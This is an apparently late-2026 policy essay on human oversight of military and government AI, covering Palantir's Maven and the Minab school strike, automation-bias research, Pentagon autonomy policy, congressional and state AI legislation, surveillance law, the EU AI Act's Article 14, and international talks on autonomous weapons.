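The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite imagery and other surveillance, into a single picture for commanders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven is used after the original intelligence is gathered and before the later stages of review. Staff enter possible targets, along with information about them from intelligence databases, and Maven helps work out which ones fit the aims of the operation. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally checked proposed targets before a crew launches a weapon.

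The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets in Iran. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing a target list from hours to several minutes. The military also used Anthropic's tools in the Iran operations, but the public doesn't know their role in any particular strike.

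Targeting with Maven also takes far fewer people, which leaves fewer who might recognise a mistake. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 staff to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq War.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds across the whole force. That was a lot to check, but we can't infer from the rate how long or how carefully anyone checked each target, because many people work in parallel and planners had started on the list before the war. If 100 teams had shared the work evenly over those 24 hours, each would have had 2.4 hours per target.

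### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

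UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed a war crime. They said its failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Their report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. In July, Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

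Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told reporters that the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The administration then demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Several other outlets have repeated this account, but mostly from the same reporting, so they add little confirmation.

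According to these officials, some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI. They expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they did. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the feature has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore possible, although nobody has shown that it would have prevented the strike on the school.

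The officials also blamed staff cuts. Hegseth had cut about 90% of the staff who help commanders avoid harming civilians, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews weren't mandatory, and it is unclear whether a reviewer would have raised concerns.

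None of this suggests that AI decided by itself to attack a school or disobeyed anyone. The database had been wrong for years, and an outdated record could have led to the same strike without any AI. AI seems to have sped up the process and given some people false confidence that the software was checking the data. People may well have approved the strike at every stage where the rules required approval, and still have had no real chance of learning that the building was a school.

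Officials haven't yet answered to the public for Minab. The Pentagon hasn't released its report, although officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, promised Congress transparency in May. Until the report comes out, voters and most members of Congress can't judge how much of the blame belongs to the database, the software, the staff cuts or the order to move quickly.

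### Do people defer to automated advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

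The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

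Cadets also paid attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the AI or analyst had extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. West Point's teaching about AI may explain why cadets differed from the public, but the experiment didn't test this.

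Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because it counts anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. The cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519 trials. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include many in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right.

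Giving humans the final say doesn't always protect civilians, because people sometimes reject good automated advice. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the same paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

The experiment is encouraging about trained officers, but it didn't test the kind of mistake officials describe at Minab. The cadets saw a wrong recommendation and could compare it with the picture in front of them. At Minab, staff were reportedly waiting for a warning that never came, and they would have had to look for evidence elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure failures to act when a system gives no alert. They also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently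 accurate than when its accuracy varies, so better software could make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

### The case for faster systems

Waiting for a human to approve each shot is sometimes more dangerous than letting a weapon fire on its own. If 20 missiles were going to hit a ship within a minute, an operator who had to approve each interception separately would have only three seconds per missile. Directive 3000.09 therefore exempts many defensive systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. A human decides in advance to turn the system on and can step in if it malfunctions.

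Autonomy also lets a drone carry on when an enemy jams radio signals, which may make a remotely piloted drone useless by cutting it off from its pilot. Jamming is common in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A military that refused to use autonomy would lose people and equipment to one that used it.

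AI could also make targeting more careful. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that several experts want software to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a human. The school in Minab operated openly, so such a check might have found it.

The argument from defence doesn't justify the pace at Minab, because the United States chose when to attack and the school building had stood there for years. Once the war began, planners had a military reason to strike quickly, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But that didn't justify skipping checks that staff could have done beforehand.

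The Pentagon is nevertheless preparing for more autonomy in attacks. In April 2026, it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document, which is unclassified but not public, describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is the Pentagon's account of its current practice, and neither the doctrine nor the 2023 directive promises that the practice will continue.

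Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the Pentagon could loosen the limits on AI weapons by changing its own policy, without asking the supplier.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and other autonomous systems across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said. A four-star officer will lead the command. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as its start date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

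Congress has some control over the plan. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says a president can create a command under existing law and tell Congress within 60 days, though Vincent reports this one needs Congress's authorisation. The Senate would have to confirm the commander. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice by January 7, 2027, so the new Senate, with its Democratic majority, will probably consider the nominee. Hegseth also wants the command to have its own budget and buying powers, which may need legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the memo says, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

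A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority to do its own operational testing. That could shorten delays, but an organisation set up to field autonomous systems quickly would then help decide whether they are ready.

Hegseth has already sped up reviews of weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order he signed on September 28. Under the order, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

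The order doesn't change the rules on when troops may use these weapons. Drone attacks are a good reason to hurry, and there is no benefit in repeating the same safety test in three services. But reviewers who have to justify every refusal to a task force that wants faster approvals have a reason to approve. If the Pentagon extended this approach to offensive weapons, or to software that recommends targets, the people best placed to stop a bad system would find it harder to do so.

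## Can Congress and the states set binding limits?

The Pentagon can change its own rules on autonomous weapons at any time, but it can't repeal a statute. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried for the first time to put such rules into law, but Congress hadn't passed them by December 4. By then, Congress had also let a major surveillance power lapse, although the surveillance continued, and it hadn't stopped states from regulating AI companies.

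### The defense bill

Every year, Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorises spending. Few other bills are as sure to pass, so members try to attach their own measures to it. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) call the act one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy.

The Senate committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the AI section largely tracks a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Pentagon would have to:

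- design autonomous weapons so that human operators can supervise them, step in and shut them down
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- test systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt
- log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository
- keep AI out of any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The targeting records could be especially useful. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, they could show investigators what the software had recommended and why. But the Pentagon would hold them, so the public would learn little unless Congress demanded them or officials released them.

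Other parts of the text are weaker. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and keeps the directive's vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the duties on supervision and shutdown give that standard more substance. AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The Pentagon has also asked to cut the budget of the office responsible for the testing by two-thirds.

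A lot also depends on the exceptions. As Coons and Reed introduced it, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* extends reviews from weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities". That could cover software that recommends targets, such as Maven, but the bill also exempts autonomous systems that aren't weapons, which could exclude Maven. The main reviewer would be the under secretary for research and engineering, a job held by Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic.

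The same bill would let the Pentagon use a weapon that nobody continuously monitors. The defense secretary would first have to determine that the weapon is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and any congressional defense committee could block its use by objecting within 30 days. Courts might strike down that committee veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law.

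The Coons–Reed bill's ban on AI surveillance has two gaps. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. But the ban doesn't apply to "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If the law already lets the Pentagon watch someone, the Pentagon could use AI to watch a million people in the same way. Dario Amodei saw the same weakness in the all-lawful-uses clause. The ban would also cover only the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, and not the FBI or the immigration agencies.

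### What happened to the bill

The House passed its own version on July 22. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives the vote as 216 to 212 in *Defense Readout* (2026), while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. The House version would also create an AI incident reporting programme, but it leaves most of the rules on weapons to the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon would have a year to update its policy and would have to include a way to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force.

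Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome attempts to block them. On July 14, a motion to start debate on the defense bill failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. Democrats voted no for reasons unrelated to AI. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the military action against Iran and the size of the budget. The vote held up the bill's AI rules, which fellow Democrats had largely written.

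The Senate never returned to the bill, and staff from the two chambers' committees began negotiating a compromise. In early December, they expected to release a final text within days. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures restricting China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed.

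The chip measures would take real discretion away from Donald Trump, who had agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips to approved Chinese customers. They are also among the easiest limits to pass during a race, because they hurt China. Rules restricting the Pentagon's own AI lack that appeal, and the public didn't yet know whether those rules had survived the negotiations.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill by January 3, 2027, it expires and the new Congress starts again. The weapons rules might still have a chance, since Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

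### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private papers or property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police usually need one to get a record of a person's movements from a phone company. But many phone apps collect their users' locations, and companies called data brokers sell this information to almost anyone. Agencies argue that they can buy it too, because a purchase doesn't force anyone to hand anything over and so isn't a search. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office in 2021 that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys.

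AI makes these purchases much more revealing. A location record might show that a phone spends every night at one address and was near a protest on Saturday. Other records could supply the owner's name, medical purchases and donations. An analyst could always have combined these records to profile one suspect. If each profile took a day (an invented figure), a million would take about 4,000 years of full-time work. Software could profile all of those people, even if no one suspected them of anything, and update the profiles every day.

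More than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to congressional leaders in November that AI makes it cheaper and easier to compile Americans' data "to reveal our habits, associations, and beliefs", according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They want Congress to close the data broker loophole. Representative Thomas Massie's Surveillance Accountability Act might do so by requiring federal law enforcement to show probable cause before getting Americans' private digital data. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reported that the bill has been stuck in committee since April.

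### Section 702 lapses, but the spying goes on

Reformers have more leverage over Section 702, which covers warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, because it needs regular renewal. Officials can later search the collected data for Americans' messages. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend the law to 2029. The bill included new criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but no warrant requirement. In June the Senate refused, 47 to 52, to take up the bill, and the law expired a week later.

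In *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), Republican leaders warned against a lapse, quoting the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that losing the power would "significantly impair U.S. security". But existing court orders let agencies keep using it until March 17, 2027. In November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Clayton still wanted a quick renewal, because internet companies might stop cooperating. Since collection continued under the court orders, the lapse is little evidence of how much the country would lose without Section 702.

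Both parties are split over the law. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew it before the new Congress meets. Himes expects that a renewal in early 2027 would be "very different", and reformers suspect that this is why the two are hurrying. Reformers also fear that leaders will put the renewal in a must-pass bill so that there is no separate vote on warrants. Some Republicans also want limits. Republican senator Mike Lee and Democratic senator Ron Wyden are sponsoring the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would undo recent expansions of warrantless wiretapping (Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access* (2026)).

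Section 702 doesn't govern commercial data, so agencies could keep buying it even if the law stayed expired. Reformers would have to make a ban on these purchases a condition of renewing the law.

### What California and New York require

The states have made more progress than Congress, at least with AI companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties for companies of up to $1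 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act applies to similar companies from January 2027. They must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new state office will oversee the companies.

Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet or lets the state block a release. A state also can't tell the Pentagon how to use AI, because federal law is supreme. The laws can still help outsiders control what the federal government does with AI. When a company publishes its safety plan and has to report failures, voters and members of Congress learn things that the White House keeps secret under its own framework.

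### Washington against the states

Congress has considered stopping states from regulating AI several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass a moratorium, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding it to the defense bill but dropped the idea shortly before that bill passed.

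Trump signed his order against state AI laws that December. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). No court had ruled on either effort by late November.

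Federal pressure may be leading states to back down. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before a judge could rule on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill died after the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Both states may have had other reasons to back down, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law over the industry's objections. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to try again to pass AI legislation.

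The debate in Congress has shifted in the states' favor. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what California and New York now require.

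After the midterms, Trahan proposed turning the ban into a federal minimum standard that would replace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the proposal.

### The case for one federal rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a dangerous one threatens people everywhere. If California's rules are strict enough, they become the rules for the whole country. There is a democratic objection to this as well as a business one, because people in Ohio never voted for those rules.

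Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, thinks different state rules are confusing and costly, especially for small companies. Schruers's example is online safety, where some laws require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

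The burden of state laws on frontier models looks modest, because the California and New York laws have similar requirements and exempt small companies from most of them. Even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The main disagreement is over what Congress would replace the state laws with. A strong federal law would probably be better than two state ones, but freezing state laws without one would leave only voluntary promises, and Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI".

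Another reason to keep some state power is that a single federal regulator would answer to the president, who can probably fire its leaders at will. Thirty or so state attorneys general with their own laws are much harder for the White House to control.

### Can Congress make a president obey?

A president would find it hard to veto the defense bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign almost anything in it, because he wants the money for defense and the Iran war (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). West is probably a little too confident, since Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him within days.

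A president may not enforce a law even after it is signed. In 2024, Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending that instruction for a year until a sale went through. The law targeted a Chinese technology company that both parties had called a security threat. Presidents would be more tempted to ignore a rule that limited their own agencies.

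Quiet neglect of a law is harder to spot. Last year's defense act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. Three months later, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public evidence that the committee existed, though the Pentagon didn't have to announce it. The act also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until 2028, and it exempts systems with fewer than 500 users. A powerful system that only a few senior officials use could therefore escape the assessment.

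Surveillance law has the same problem. FBI director Kash Patel boasted that more than 99% of the bureau's Section 702 searches follow the rules. But *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical article in Homeland Security Newswire, reports that a secret court ruling faulted agencies for using filtering tools to search for Americans' messages without logging the searches. A compliance rate can't include searches that nobody recorded. Some of the people who might have caught this are gone. Trump fired all three Democrats on the federal privacy board, and the FBI closed its internal office for auditing these searches (Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026)).

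Congress can set limits more reliably through its control of spending. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's defense bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain goals. Under one section of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the secretary of the Air Force would lose travel money until Congress got a briefing on a laboratory project. The penalty is small, but it gives officials who want to travel a reason to comply. Congress is better at stopping spending than at forcing it. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. A ban on funding a particular AI use would therefore be more reliable than an order to fund oversight.

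The Pentagon still needs money for AI. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a budget process that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans have until January 3 to pass the funding without Democratic votes.

### What the new majorities can change

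If everyone votes, the Democrats will need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. They will also need four Republican senators to get most bills to a vote. Any new limit on the president's use of AI will need substantial Republican support, unless Trump agrees to it or wants something else in the same bill.

Investigations are easier. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, plans to bring back its oversight subcommittee and call more senior officials to testify in public. Questioning can uncover a lot. On December 2, a House committee still under Republican control learned from Nvidia's top lawyer that Chinese technology companies had helped edit feedback on American conditions for selling them chips (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*). But Nvidia had strong reasons to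 cooperate. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to Trump. Congress can also sue, but that may take years.

Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and they won attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Those attorneys general can defend state AI laws in court.

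The new majorities' greatest strength is refusing to act, but this helps only where the president needs a new law. If Congress doesn't pass a preemption law, the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down. But unless Congress acts, the Pentagon can still change its directive on autonomous weapons, and agencies can keep buying commercial data. Section 702 is the best opportunity, because the court orders run out on March 17 and officials badly want it back. Democrats could demand a warrant requirement and a ban on agencies buying Americans' data in return for renewing it, if Himes and Warner don't help Republicans renew it first.

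## Do rules outside the United States hold up better?

Congress has never passed a general AI law, but the European Union adopted one in 2024. The EU's AI Act binds companies and public authorities in all 27 member countries, and no national government can cancel it by order. It demands more human control over AI in hiring, welfare and much of policing than US federal law does. But it does not cover armies or intelligence services, and the EU postponed the Act's main rules on human oversight less than a week before they were due to apply.

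### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. Examples include systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The category also includes many systems for policing, border control and the courts.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current text. Companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

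- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the training and authority to do it. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

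Like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a human to approve every decision. But it is much more specific about what the human must be able to do, and because it is law, the officials it restrains can't rewrite it themselves. It can't guarantee that overseers have enough time to use their powers. A welfare officer with 300 cases to get through in a morning might not use any of them.

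Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their freedom.

### The largest models

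The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of human control among the risks to assess.

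Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine developers and, unlike California or New York under their AI laws, order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It must give its reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, allow the company at least ten working days to respond. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. By contrast, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with Howard Lutnick's letter. The Commission could also act quickly by calling a case urgent, but its power comes from a statute about AI that legislators debated in public, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in June.

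### What the EU postponed

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the "digital omnibus". The final version took effect on July 27, 2026.

| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
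| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | – | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems sold on their own, including Article 14 | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, including Article 14 | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay also exempts more systems, because most of those already on the market when the rules start will not have to comply until their makers significantly change the design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into compliance.

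Competitiveness was part of the stated case for the package, but officials also gave other reasons for the delay. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the aims as simplifying the Act, reducing the burden on business and fixing implementation problems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the more specific reason that the technical standards and guidelines companies were supposed to use to translate the legal requirements into daily work weren't ready. This is a respectable reason for waiting, since a company can't easily prove that its system allows "effective" oversight if nobody has said how to measure it. But the EU chose not to keep the deadline for public authorities or for the simplest duties, although it could have.

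The postponement was lawful and public, with votes in the European Parliament and approval by national governments. Because of it, no company or police force has yet had to obey Article 14, so there is no evidence of how well the article works.

### Where European law stops

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. If an EU country's army used software like Maven to pick targets, Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to watch for automation bias. The law of war would still apply, as it does to the United States. The exclusion exists partly because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member country.

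A company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army still has to meet the Act's duties for the civilian version. But the Act offers no way to find out what an intelligence agency does with the model once it has it.

The European Court of Human Rights has more power here. It belongs to the 46-member Council of Europe, not the EU, and hears complaints about national security as well as ordinary policing. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let a publisher challenge Russia's phone-tapping system without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. The US Supreme Court had dismissed the challenge to Section 702 two years earlier for lack of such proof. In 2021, the European court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised it. Someone who suspects that a spy agency is using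 AI to profile people would therefore have a better chance of a hearing in Europe than in the United States, but it might take years. The British ruling came eight years after Edward Snowden's leaks.

### A treaty on AI and democracy

The Council of Europe (2024) has also drawn up a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. Countries that join must adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that AI isn't used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. They must also provide oversight of AI, remedies for people whose human rights it violates, and an independent body to monitor compliance. If a government thinks a use of AI is incompatible with democracy or the rule of law, it must consider whether to ban that use.

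The treaty's exceptions are as broad as the AI Act's. National defence is exempt, and a country doesn't have to apply the treaty to AI that protects its national security interests, provided it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. That condition offers some protection, but each government would judge for itself whether it had met it. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who thought the treaty's principles so "overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it might be hard to enforce.

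The convention can't be enforced yet because it hasn't taken effect. The EU and twenty countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, have signed it, but only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if enough countries ratified it this month, it couldn't take effect before April 2027.

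The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) discusses why governments are slow to ratify the treaty. Ratification can require a vote in parliament and new national laws. Signing gives a government some of the credit and commits it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The US signed under Joe Biden, but ratification would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The treaty would set up a conference of member countries that could develop shared expectations about what it requires, but the conference couldn't punish anyone.

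### The Geneva agreement on autonomous weapons

Both European texts leave military AI to other forums. The main one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. On September 4, 2026, a group of experts from those states agreed on what rules for autonomous weapons might contain. The group's Dutch chair said the text included a requirement for control and human judgment to make sure that weapons comply with the law of war, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

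States already disagree about what they accepted. Russia's delegate said that each country should decide for itself what form human control takes. Turkey's delegate, in another United Nations transcript, denied that the words set any new legal standard or required constant direct control of a weapon. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. The wording that remains has the same weakness as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a government can endorse either phrase without changing its practice.

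The member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Early on November 21, the delegates announced a compromise that gives experts two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a softer word (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

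Russia's delegate argued against a ban on autonomous weapons, saying that the law of war already covers them and that they could reduce harm to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that some of these weapons are unpredictable, and that letting an algorithm decide whom to kill is wrong however accurate it becomes. Better technology could answer only the first objection.

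The treaty works by consensus, so the countries with the most advanced weapons can block any limit on them. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty without the others, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

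### What the United States and China put in writing

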